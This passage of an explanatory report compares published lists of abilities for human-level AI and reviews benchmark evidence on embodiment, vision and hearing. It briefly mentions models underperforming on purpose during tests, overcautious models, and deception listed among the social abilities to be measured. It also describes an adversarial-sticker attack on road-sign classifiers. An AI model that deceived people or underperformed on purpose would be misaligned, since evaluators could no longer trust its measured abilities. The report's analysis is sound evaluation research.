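| Domain | Narrow abilities and their weights | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture (2% each) | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words (1%), comprehension, writing and English usage (3% each) | Find the typing errors in a passage. |
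| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus (2% each) | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several bags. |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction (4%), deduction and theory of mind (2% each), planning and adaptation (1% each) | Say whether a shopper carrying a can of crisps to the till knows that they are mouldy. |
| Working memory | Visual (4%), text, sound and combinations of senses (2% each) | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list. |
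| Long-term memory storage | Associations (4%), stories and events (3%), exact wording or layout (3%) | Recall what you discussed with someone yesterday. |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency (6%), avoiding made-up facts (4%) | Respond to a question about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, where he never fought. |
| Visual processing | Perception (4%), producing images and video (3%), visual reasoning (2%), scanning (1%) | Find the path to the centre of a maze. |
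| Auditory processing | Speech recognition (4%), voice (3%), speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement (1% each) | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. |
| Speed | Ten simple skills, such as reading, reacting and comparing (1% each) | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but do not supply a finished test. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the examples and whatever good benchmarks exist at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, because a model can do well on a set of questions without having mastered the underlying task. Specifying tasks keeps the list from going out of date as quickly as a fixed benchmark would, but it also means that two graders can give the same system different scores, which the researchers accept. In their own grading,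 GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

CHC theory supports the choice of domains better than it supports the scores, because the weights do not come from the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain 10% to reward breadth, and say that other weightings would be reasonable. Some of the resulting weights are odd, such as 1% for drawing circles with a mouse, the same as for planning. They define AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult, but a score of 100% requires mastery of everything in the table, which few people with a degree would have.

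A deeper problem with using factor analysis to decide what an AI needs is that the method relies on differences between people. If almost everyone can do something equally well, such as recognising a chair or remembering that they had breakfast, scores on it hardly vary, so it can't show up as a factor. Yet these are often the abilities that machines lack. Hendrycks and colleagues get round this by writing easy tasks, such as recalling yesterday's conversation, but the evidence for CHC theory does not support including those tasks on the list. Correlations between abilities may also be different in machines. Someone who can summarise a long novel can nearly always remember a conversation about it the next day, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading comprehension and zero for storing new memories.

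### Ten faculties from research on the mind

For the Google DeepMind list, Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of research from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Studies of patients can show that two abilities are separate when this isn't clear from test scores. Some people with amnesia, for example, can learn and retain a new skill but can't remember new facts. This is evidence that learning a skill and learning a fact are separate abilities, even if the same healthy people tend to be good at both.

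Eight of the ten "faculties" are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in images, sound and text, from detecting edges to understanding a scene
- **Generation:** producing text, speech, movements, computer commands and internal thoughts
- **Attention:** staying focused, ignoring distractions and noticing unexpected changes
- **Learning:** forming concepts, and learning from rewards, from practice and by watching others
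- **Memory:** keeping track of facts, events, skills and intentions, and forgetting what is out of date
- **Reasoning:** deduction, induction, analogy, mathematics and finding the likeliest explanation
- **Metacognition:** knowing one's limits, judging how confident to be and noticing errors
- **Executive functions:** setting goals, planning, resisting habits and switching between ways of thinking

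The other two are composites, which use several basic faculties together. Problem solving ranges from everyday situations to scientific discovery. Social cognition covers reading social cues, theory of mind, and skills such as cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Burnell and colleagues note that persuasion and deception could be harmful, but include them because people can do them.

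The definitions concern what a system achieves, not how. For instance, Burnell and colleagues don't require an AI to have the short-term or long-term stores into which psychologists usually divide human memory. They ask only how much information it can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. They also want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and may be unable to separate them.

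Hendrycks and colleagues take a stricter view. They use the term "capability contortions" for a system's use of one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread all its past conversations every time it answers. They regard this as a workaround because it takes a lot of computation and breaks down over weeks of accumulated material. Under DeepMind's approach, it counts as memory for as long as it works. The two approaches could therefore give opposite results on an hour-long test, but they would agree on a test long enough for the workaround to fail.

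Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the mechanism can make a test measure the wrong ability. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, for example, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. They suggest deciding case by case which tools to allow. Text raises a similar issue, because language models receive it directly, while people have to see the letters or feel them in braille. Here they propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

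Burnell and colleagues would rate a system on each faculty separately, against their large human baseline. They want each faculty tested with several tasks that differ in format and difficulty, because the quirks of any one format can raise or lower a score. They also want an estimate of the uncertainty in each rating. The profiles in their paper are of three invented systems, and they have not rated a real one. Good tests were scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

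### A contest for the missing tests

To fill these gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest in March 2026 on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Entrants had a month to design tests in five areas: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each area and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. The results were due on 1 June.

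One of the prizes for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a set of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two designers, describes the games. In the farm games, the player can gather resources by hand each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the target changes, and the player may need a new strategy. In the battle games, two teams of three creatures fight, and the player has to discover which types of creature beat which. The types' strengths or the opponent's behaviour can change. Each game has four versions, with 100 scenarios per version.

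Some models failed by sticking with choices that no longer worked. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be ready before the game ended. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but decided to finish what it had started. Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but went back to check worse ones. When it finally committed, around turn 13, the strengths reversed, and it did not look for a new match-up. Five people tried the games and found them easy.

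These are good examples of failing to change course, which executive functions are supposed to prevent. The designer attributes Qwen's failure to both poor working memory and inflexibility. DeepMind lists working memory and flexibility as executive functions, so the game may detect a weakness in executive function without showing which part is weak. Five testers are also far too few for the comparison with the general population that DeepMind wants.

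The designer also has more basic doubts. A model might not be performing as well as it can, and a differently worded prompt might change its score. There is also little evidence that doing well in such games predicts doing well at real work, whereas psychologists have decades of research on that question for human tests. The designer concludes that a good test should either closely match a real use or give stable results when the wording and context change, and that Turn Bench does neither.

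The designers also entered the metacognition category, where the problem was how to measure a model's confidence. Asking it for a percentage is easy, but the answer may have no connection with how it acts. The designer's alternative is to make it bet. Suppose a model wins $1 for a right answer, loses $3 for a wrong one and gets nothing if it declines to answer. If p is its probability of being right, its average gain from answering is

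p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. A model that answers is acting as if it is at least 75% sure, and different stakes test different levels of confidence. This assumes that the model is trying to maximise its average winnings and is indifferent to risk. An overcautious model would look less confident than it is, so the test could confuse a capability with a propensity.

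### How the method shapes the list

All four lists include memory, learning, reasoning, planning in some form, and the understanding of other people. This agreement is some evidence that these abilities matter, since the groups reached them by different routes. However, the groups were not entirely independent. José Hernández-Orallo, for example, co-wrote the OECD's metacognition scale and gave feedback on DeepMind's list. They also differ on several other abilities:

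| Ability | Adams and colleagues | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | A separate area | No scale | No separate domain | A separate faculty |
| Motivation | A separate area | No scale, though top-level creativity requires the AI's own goals | Absent | Only setting and keeping goals |
| Judging one's own knowledge | No separate area | Half of one scale | Mostly avoiding made-up facts (4%) | A separate faculty |
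| Facts and school subjects | Entries under memory and quantitative skill | Part of several scales | Three domains (30%) | Mostly part of memory |
| Speed | Absent | Mainly time limits on handling objects | A separate domain (10%) | Measured separately from the faculties |

The methods explain much of this. Psychologists first developed intelligence tests to compare schoolchildren, and a factor can appear only if somebody has written tests for it. A list based on such tests unsurprisingly gives 30% of its marks to knowledge, literacy and mathematics and another 10% to speed. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because in a machine it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although they still want to measure it. Attention is probably on their list partly because it has been a major subject of laboratory research. Adams and colleagues included motivation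 because they wanted to build complete agents that act over long periods, and such agents need some reason to act. The OECD was interested in work, and devoted two of its nine scales to robots.

Expert judgement can cover abilities for which no tests exist, but it depends heavily on who the experts are. Test statistics leave less to judgement, but only for abilities that vary between people and that psychologists have chosen to test. A literature review can use many more kinds of evidence, but someone still has to choose among different ways of dividing up the mind. For example, working memory is a full domain for Hendrycks and colleagues but one of six executive functions for Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind. It would therefore count for much less in a total based on DeepMind's faculties, even if both groups tested it in the same way.

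Researchers could settle such differences by finding out which weaknesses make a system fail at real tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings between people. They call their ten faculties a hypothesis and say researchers still have to establish how each one relates to real-world performance.

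## How much weight do the lists give to the senses, the body and social life?

The table compares five lists on the abilities people use to perceive their surroundings, handle objects, find their way and get on with each other. It uses the 2024 version of McKinsey's list.

| Ability | McKinsey | Adams and colleagues | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
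| Sight | One of eight capabilities | Part of perception, one of 14 areas | One of nine scales | A domain worth 10% | 13 abilities within perception, one of ten faculties |
| Hearing | One of eight | Part of perception | No scale, though speech comes under language | A domain worth 10% | 11 abilities within perception |
| Touch and smell | Absent | Smell is an entry under perception | Touch is part of manipulation; no scale for smell | Absent | Named without details |
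| Hand skill | One of eight | Part of actuation, with tool use | One of nine | Only moving a pointer (1%) | One line on motor control |
| Navigation | One of eight | Movement is part of actuation | Part of robotic intelligence, one of nine | Only a sense of location, within visual working memory (4%) | No item, though spatial memory is one |
| Social engagement | One of eight | Three areas: social interaction, emotion, and modelling oneself and others | One of nine | Theory of mind (2%), with a little in other domains | One of ten faculties |

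### Working out the shares

Five of McKinsey's eight capabilities (63%) appear in the table, as do four of the OECD's nine scales (44%) and five of the 14 areas that Adams and colleagues listed (36%). Hendrycks and colleagues give these abilities 23% of the marks: 10% each for sight and hearing, 2% for theory of mind and 1% for moving a pointer. Burnell and colleagues give them two of their ten faculties, perception and social cognition, and a line on motor control under generation.

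Only Hendrycks and colleagues chose weights. The other percentages are shares of headings, so they depend on how finely each list divides abilities. In 2020, McKinsey put sight and hearing under one heading, and its share was four headings in seven, or 57%. Splitting that heading raised the share to 63% without adding a sense. The OECD's 44% is probably too high, because its robotic intelligence scale covers much more than navigation. The OECD rates robots on the complexity of the task and surroundings, how abstractly the task is stated, the social interaction and ethical issues involved, and uncertainty.

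The 23% is also debatable. It includes 3% for producing images and video and 3% for the quality of the AI's own voice, neither of which is perception. Without them the share falls to 17%. If we keep them and add the marks for remembering sights and sounds, it rises to 29%. Burnell and colleagues mention generating images directly as something AI systems can do and people can't. That makes it an odd requirement for human-level AI, although people can draw.

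An ability with a low weight is still required. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%, so an AI that did everything else but couldn't move a pointer would fall just short. McKinsey requires all eight of its capabilities. The weights affect how close to AGI an unfinished system appears, but whether it counts as AGI depends on which abilities are listed. An AI with no sense of touch could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It would probably fail McKinsey's list, even though touch has no heading there, because braiding hair or performing surgery would be very hard without it.

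### Different abilities under the same heading

Lists that include hearing can still require different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues test speech and music, but not working out where a sound comes from. Locating sounds is McKinsey's main example of hearing, and Burnell and colleagues include it too, along with separating simultaneous sounds and understanding a scene by ear. An AI that transcribed speech perfectly but couldn't tell which side a car was approaching from could get full marks for hearing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. The OECD has no scale designed to reveal this problem.

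Hendrycks and colleagues do test some knowledge about space and movement, but a system could answer their questions correctly without being able to move. In one example, the AI has to say whether the fridge is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. In another, it has to choose the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase.

Hendrycks and colleagues also spread social abilities across several domains. They put empathy (understanding what someone feels) under common sense and recognising emotion in a face under describing images. They give picking out the angriest of several voices as an example of a speed test. Theory of mind is the only social ability scored separately, so an AI could have a serious social weakness that its total score doesn't show.

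The OECD's scale is much more demanding. It covers four skills, which are communicating, handling emotions, perceiving social cues and solving social problems. It also considers whether the AI has a body, remembers past encounters and has a distinct identity. At level 4, an AI should be able to attract a waiter's attention or decide when to interrupt a group. The OECD accepts that some social interaction needs no body, but holds that full human interaction takes place over time between individuals with bodies. On this view, a chatbot can't reach the top of the scale, however well it understands people.

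These choices affect how AI is rated. The OECD, whose ratings date from November 2024, wrote that AI lacked theory of mind. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for it. GPT-5 was newer and may well have been better, but the standards also differed. Hendrycks and colleagues use short questions, such as the one about mouldy crisps, while the OECD considered whether AI could infer people's intentions during an interaction.

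### The CHC abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues left out

Hendrycks and colleagues based their list on CHC theory, but the theory doesn't explain why their list leaves out touch and movement. Their co-author Kevin McGrew has proposed extending CHC theory with abilities for touch, smell, the sense of one's own movement (kinesthetic ability) and the control of movement (psychomotor ability). Psychomotor ability includes finger dexterity and hand steadiness, which is very close to what McKinsey means by fine motor skill. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) also count sensory processing among the theory's broad abilities.

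The proposed additions are less well established than reasoning or vocabulary, and the main intelligence tests don't measure them. Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason for omitting them, which is that they want to measure the mind and not its actuators or sensors. They don't mention smell. In discussing the limits of their list, they attribute kinesthetic abilities to the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, so a reader could easily conclude that CHC theory doesn't include these abilities.

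The wish to measure only the mind seems a weak reason to leave out touch, because sight and hearing depend on sensors too. Researchers get round this by giving an AI ready-made pictures and recordings, so that the quality of its camera or microphone doesn't matter. In principle they could do the same for touch by recording the readings from a glove full of pressure sensors and asking the AI what the hand was holding. A better reason may be that touch lacks the standard formats that let almost any model use pictures and sound.

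The mind is harder to separate from the hardware in movement, but a comparison by Brooks suggests that much of the skill is in the control. He described a plastic reach grabber with two fingers, one grasping motion and no sense of touch at the tips, and wrote in 2018 that anyone who had played with one had been more dexterous than any robot hand in history. If people can do so much with such a simple tool, poor hands can't fully explain why robots are clumsy. The comparison isn't perfect, because the person still has a flexible wrist and can feel some force through the handle.

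A test could address the concern about actuators by having a person operate a robot by remote control and then having the AI operate the same robot on the same task. Because the hardware would be identical, a large gap in the person's favour would be evidence that the AI was worse at controlling it. A gap in the AI's favour would be harder to interpret, because remote control can give a person a poor view and a delayed response. Burnell and colleagues define motor control in a way that suits such a test, as the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators". They also separate carrying out an action from deciding which action to attempt, but they say very little about what the tests should contain.

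### Three claims about bodies

Leaving out movement might still be right if an AGI doesn't need a body. People who argue about this often confuse three claims:

- An AI needs a body to become intelligent.
- An AI needs a body to be intelligent.
- An AI needs a body to do human work.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an AI might need to learn from a robot's experience but not need the robot afterwards. It might also be fully intelligent without a body but unable to fix a tap.

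McKinsey's account of embodied cognition mixes two separate claims. In 2020, McKinsey introduced the idea as a hypothesis about how a mind develops, but then found merit in it because doorknobs, staircases and lift buttons suit human bodies. The 2024 explainer joined the two claims with the word "because". The design of buildings is a good reason to give a robot a human shape if it has to work in them, but it is no evidence that the robot needs that shape to develop a mind.

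The primer also says that people would probably bond only with robots that look like us. That would be a reason to build humanoid robots, but again not evidence about intelligence. The claim is also doubtful, since volunteers took readily to Kismet, a robot that was only a head, and Sony sells its AIBO robot as a dog.

### Does an AI need a body to become intelligent?

McKinsey describes the embodied cognition hypothesis as being about what robots need in order to develop "in the same way as humans do", which leaves open whether an AI could develop in another way. Language models suggest that it can, at least for many abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, reading and writing, and theory of mind, none of which it learned by moving through a physical environment.

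A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the people who wrote the training text had bodies. A model may be able to predict that a glass bottle will probably break on concrete because people have dropped bottles and written about it. It is fair to say that someone needed a body to acquire this knowledge, but that doesn't show that the AI needed one too.

The defender could also point to what GPT-5 did badly. It got no marks for visual reasoning, which includes rotating and folding shapes in the mind, and only a quarter of those for visual working memory. Children may learn such things partly by handling objects and moving around. However, GPT-5 also got no marks for distinguishing speech sounds or judging music, so it may simply have been poor at using images and sound, whether or not a body would have helped. The scores are from 2025, an early stage of a fast-moving field.

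Human development provides another test of the hypothesis. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk, yet they typically develop normal intelligence. This is evidence that a child doesn't need to move around independently to become intelligent. It doesn't show that a child could become intelligent without a body, because these children can see, hear and feel, and other people carry them and put things in their hands.

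In their paper on levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues allowed that experience of the physical world might be necessary for some cognitive tasks. Even if it is, a capability list wouldn't need a separate entry for having a body, because the cognitive tasks would already test whether an AI had acquired the necessary knowledge, by whatever means.

### Does an AI need a body to be intelligent?

Morris and colleagues did not consider physical abilities a prerequisite for AGI. They noted that most definitions of AGI concern cognitive tasks, by which they meant non-physical ones, and that AI's physical abilities seemed to lag behind its other abilities. But they did consider some metacognitive abilities prerequisites, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help.

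The agreement among definitions is evidence of how people use the term, which matters when the question is partly about what a word means. The lag in robotics is a weaker consideration, because an ability doesn't become less important to general intelligence when it is hard to build into machines. The lag is still a good reason to report physical and cognitive results separately, so that slow progress in physical skills doesn't hide fast progress elsewhere. There is also some tension between their claim that physical skill makes a system more general and their scale, which rates general systems on a range of non-physical tasks. A system gains nothing on that scale by acquiring physical skills.

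People with severe paralysis provide a stronger argument. After a stroke in 1995, the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir by blinking to choose letters as an assistant recited the alphabet. He was clearly still intelligent, so hand skill and walking can't be necessary for intelligence. Bauby had used his body for more than forty years before the stroke, so his case doesn't show whether he needed it to become intelligent. He could also still see and hear, so the argument supports leaving movement out of the lists, but not perception.

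Brooks has spent his career building robots, which makes him a useful critic here. McKinsey quotes him on behaviour-based robots, which run several simple behaviours at once instead of following one central plan. When the behaviours conflict, he says, the demands of physics on "a body embedded in the world" ultimately resolve the conflict. This explains why one kind of robot works well, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent system has to resolve conflicts that way. A program that plans deliveries, for example, can use explicit priorities.

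In his own essay, Brooks imagines two AI workers, a robot that cares for an elderly person at home and a planner that designs services such as a dialysis ward. He says robots' inability to handle floppy materials, including human bodies, is a big problem for the care robot but acceptable for the planner. So he treats dexterity as a requirement of the job rather than of intelligence in general.

Brooks is stricter about perception. He thinks people have perhaps a hundred perceptual tricks, such as seeing a red object as red in any light and recognising a face from a tiny picture, and that neither AI could do its job without them. This is convincing for the care robot, which has to know what its employer means by "That red one, over there!", but less so for the planner, which could get much of what it needs from floor plans, records and conversations. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system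 may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each extra one is likely to help.

### Does an AI need a body to do human work?

Roughly two-thirds of US work hours are non-physical, according to the website Think Insights, which leaves about a third that are physical. Yee and colleagues estimate that software could in theory do 44% of all work hours and robots 13%. Together, these figures imply that software could do about two-thirds of the non-physical hours and robots about 40% of the physical ones. The split is approximate, and an hour of work can involve both physical and non-physical tasks.

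In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) used language models to break 1,961 work activities from the O\*NET database into 15,817 small actions, which they grouped into seven classes. Physical work with tools was at one extreme of exposure to AI and planning and design was at the other, with a large gap between them. A single score for an occupation averages over such differences. For instance, an AI without a body could help an electrician plan a circuit but couldn't pull the cable through the wall. The OECD also found that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision.

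Whether AGI needs a body depends on the definition. Gubrud's definition covered essentially any industrial or military operation, so it requires physical work. OpenAI's charter mentions only "most" economically valuable work. A system that did all non-physical work would do most work measured by hours, though not necessarily by economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical tasks from AGI and use a different term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

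Their distinction seems right for a list meant to describe a mind, as long as nobody uses a high score to predict what will happen to electricians or carers. It would be wrong for McKinsey's readers, who run companies with warehouses, kitchens and hospitals as well as offices. They would learn little about much of their work from a list that leaves out hand skill.

### Far more tests for language than for hands

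Listing an ability is of limited use without good tests for it, and researchers have spread their tests very unevenly across abilities. *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) linked 328 AI benchmarks to fourteen abilities, including navigation and social interaction. Research was especially intense on processing images and sound, and on sensorimotor interaction, which combines sensing with movement. Much of the sensorimotor work used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, often in games and simulations, so it was weak evidence about how well AI handles real objects.

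The OECD's more recent review found far more tests for language than for manipulation, social interaction or robotics, though it isn't a full count. It found thousands of language tests, which researchers group into about 40 types of task. It identified five to ten AI benchmarks for problem solving at each of its five levels. Manipulation had only 11 benchmark tasks, and even fewer had leaderboards that compare several systems over time. The OECD describes the benchmarks for social interaction and robotic intelligence as few, without giving a number. Robotics also has competitions in areas such as manufacturing, space exploration and services for people. These figures mix tests with tasks and date from around the end of 2024, so they support only rough comparisons.

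The imbalance has a practical cause. Anyone can download a language test and run it on a new model the same day, while a test of hand skill needs a robot, a set of objects and someone to reset them after each attempt. Social interaction is also hard to test, because people tend to believe an AI is responding to them socially even when it isn't. An evaluator who asks users whether the AI understood them may instead be measuring how easily people form that impression.

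## Can AI see and hear as well as people?

The best AI models of 2026 do much worse than people at several visual tasks that young children find easy, such as following a line through a tangle or counting a stack of blocks. They are better at naming what is in a picture. There is less evidence on hearing, and most of it is older, but it suggests a similar pattern. Models do well when a sound's content is easy to put into words, and badly when the answer depends on small differences in loudness or direction.

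### How a model takes in an image

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. To add sight, engineers usually attach a second network, called a vision encoder, that turns an image into lists of the same kind. A typical design works like this:

1. The software resizes the image to fit the encoder, for example to 336 by 336 pixels.
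2. It cuts the image into square patches. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels give 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a value for red, green and blue.
3. The encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts it in the light of the other patches. A patch of brown fur near an ear comes to represent part of a dog.
4. A small connecting network converts these lists into the language model's format, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question.

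Detail can disappear at several of these steps. If the original photograph was 3,360 pixels wide, each new pixel averages a 10-by-10 block, so a thin black line may become a faint grey smear. Some designs also merge neighbouring patches to reduce computation.

Training can also cause a less obvious loss of detail. Developers often train encoders on pictures paired with captions. The caption "a maze for children" is correct whichever path leads to the centre, so training on it does little to make the encoder preserve the path. Cropping and enlarging part of an image can recover detail lost in resizing, but it won't help much with the maze if the encoder has never learned to represent paths.

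### Recognising objects

Among visual abilities, recognition is the one in which AI has most plausibly reached the human level. In ImageNet, a well-known test, a system assigns photographs to 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The human error rate that researchers usually quote is 5.1%, and neural networks beat it in 2015. However, that figure came from one person, who practised first and then labelled 1,500 photographs. Many of the categories are dog breeds that most people couldn't name, so the test measures specialist knowledge as well as sight.

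Networks may also get the right answer in a different way from people. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes a study led by Biyu He of New York University. The researchers tested more than 200 neural networks and a group of people on distorted images, varying shape, texture and internal detail separately. When only the overall shape remained, the networks consistently did worse than the people. The researchers concluded that networks rely on local patterns, whereas people fall back on the outline.

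This matters for the first of Rodney Brooks's goals, recognising objects as well as a two-year-old, because a child can identify an unfamiliar chair by its general shape. A comparison of existing networks can't establish Voss's claim that the gap is structural and impossible to fix, because it doesn't cover every way of training a network. But the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one design, because the comparison included many different networks.

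Tests of vision-language models are harder to interpret. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports scores from PerceptionBench, a test by Lin and colleagues that measures ten perceptual skills separately. On fine-grained recognition, or telling similar things apart, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% in September 2026 and Seed-2.1-Pro scored 56.6%. These figures come without human scores, so they don't show how far the models are from human level.

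### Do stickers on a stop sign still fool AI?

McKinsey's main example of poor machine vision in 2020 was that tape or stickers on a stop sign had fooled self-driving cars. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2018, researchers attacked road-sign classifiers they had trained themselves, not the software of a car on sale.

The researchers didn't place the stickers at random. They used a computer to search for a pattern δ, restricted to small areas of the sign, that would make the average of

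J(f(x + δ), y\*)

as low as possible over many photographs x of the sign from different distances and angles. Here f is the classifier, y\* is the wrong answer the attackers want, such as a speed limit of 45, and J measures how far the classifier's output is from that answer. The search produced a few black and white rectangles that a person would take for graffiti. Engineers call such an input an adversarial example.

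McKinsey, following Brooks, took the failure as evidence that AI is bad at seeing colours as constant. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the classifier could only choose among types of road sign, and its answer didn't show whether it had registered the red. The classifier more likely failed because it relied on local patterns, which stickers disrupt, more than on the sign's octagonal outline. The study by He suggests that many networks still have this weakness.

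Part of the 2020 claim probably still holds, because someone who can probe a network in detail can often find a small change that fools it. But stickers designed for one classifier may not work on another, and a recent vision-language model is very different from the small classifiers of 2018. The old experiment doesn't show that such a model would misread a taped stop sign, let alone that a car with several sensors would drive through it.

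### Depth from a single image

McKinsey also wrote in 2020 that vision systems were largely unable to extract depth from still images. The task is hard because a single image is ambiguous. An object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height

h = fH / Z,

where f depends on the camera. A 1.8-metre adult at six metres and a 30-centimetre doll at one metre have the same H/Z, so they fill the same height in the picture. To tell them apart, a viewer needs other clues, such as the usual size of things, which objects hide others, and how the floor recedes.

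Networks can learn these clues from photographs in which someone has measured the distance to each point. Researchers had been training networks to estimate depth this way since 2014, so McKinsey's claim was already too strong when it appeared.

General-purpose models still have difficulty with depth. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.5% on the depth questions in PerceptionBench. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.7% on questions about where something was in the image. Part of the difference may come from the questions themselves, but it makes sense that position is easier, because the model can get an object's position directly from the image patches but has to infer its distance.

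### Counting and tracing lines

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, set out to test visual skills that people develop before or alongside language. They started from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, then wrote 388 questions of 22 types, leaving out images that needed much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all of them and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. These are some of the results, in per cent:

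| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow curves through crossings | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Work out what lines connect | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Solve a maze | 95 | 30 | 15 | 8.3 |
| Count matching patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 | 6.7 |
| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Predict the result of folding paper | 95.8 | 50 | 45.8 | 5.6 |

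Each type has about 18 questions on average, so the individual figures are rough. Gemini scored 83.3% on one line task and 13.2% on another, which suggests that "tracing lines" is not a single skill that a model either has or lacks.

In one of the questions, winding lines that cross each other join a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the viewer has to say which bin each item goes into. The cup leads to blue, the newspaper to yellow and the core to green. Gemini answered green for the cup and blue for the core. In its written reasoning, it followed the cup's line down the left side, along the bottom and up to the wrong bin, having switched lines at a crossing. It got the newspaper right only by elimination, after tracing the other two lines incorrectly.

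A person's eye tends to follow a line straight through a crossing. A model that has to decide at each crossing which line to follow has many chances to make a mistake. If it chose correctly 90% of the time and the choices were independent, its chance of getting through seven crossings without a mistake would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and lower still for longer tangles.

Chen and colleagues also gave a 20-question version to children of 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points, or four questions, behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, so the age comparisons are only approximate. In another test, *KidVis* (2026), children of six and seven averaged 95.3 and GPT-5 scored 67.3, whereas the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 34.4% on BabyVision.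 The size of the gap between models and children depends heavily on the choice of questions.

The models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones have improved. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, an article from June 2026, describes hands-on tests of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Both consistently solved many image problems that had defeated the best models a year earlier, when models still struggled to read a clock face or count the items in a picture. But the author rated their geometric reasoning as no better than a young child's, and thought that much further progress might require fundamental design changes. Among the leading models for which *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* gives results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on PerceptionBench's counting questions, with 62.4%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 52.9%.

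### Where does the detail go?

Chen and colleagues argue that models make mistakes on visual questions because they turn what they see into descriptions and then reason about the descriptions, which leave out the details that matter. In one question, the viewer has to find the piece that fits a gap in a pattern of hexagons, which a person would do by comparing the outlines. Gemini described one option as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", and then chose the wrong piece.

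That fits the example, but a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer. The vision encoder's lists of numbers also aren't words, and could in principle preserve an outline that would be very hard to describe.

Another experiment suggests that the problem is in the encoder. *Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* describes perceptual tasks that are trivial for people but that leading models failed badly. Retraining the language part of a model on these tasks didn't help, nor did showing the model worked examples, but retraining the vision part produced rapid improvement. If the encoder had been passing on the necessary detail, the language part would probably have learned to use it.

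In a further test, designed for a different purpose, Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of their questions so that a model could answer by drawing on the image, for instance by marking a route through a maze. If putting shapes into words were the main obstacle, drawing should help. The best of three image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three solved any of the mazes. The comparison is imperfect, because these are different models from the ones that answered in words, and drawing accurately is a skill in itself. Still, the results don't support the idea that models see well but can't put what they see into words.

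More reasoning and larger models helped only a little. Letting the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family reason at length raised its score from 19.5% to 22.2%. A version about a seventh of the size scored 17.4%. The encoder is probably the main problem, and language may make it worse.

### Spatial reasoning

People can usually tell that two photographs show the same room from different corners. To do this, they have to work out roughly where things are in three dimensions and imagine them from another position. Researchers at Princeton University made a test of this ability, SSoN (Same Space or Not). Yang (2026) gives the main results in *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准*, a November report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

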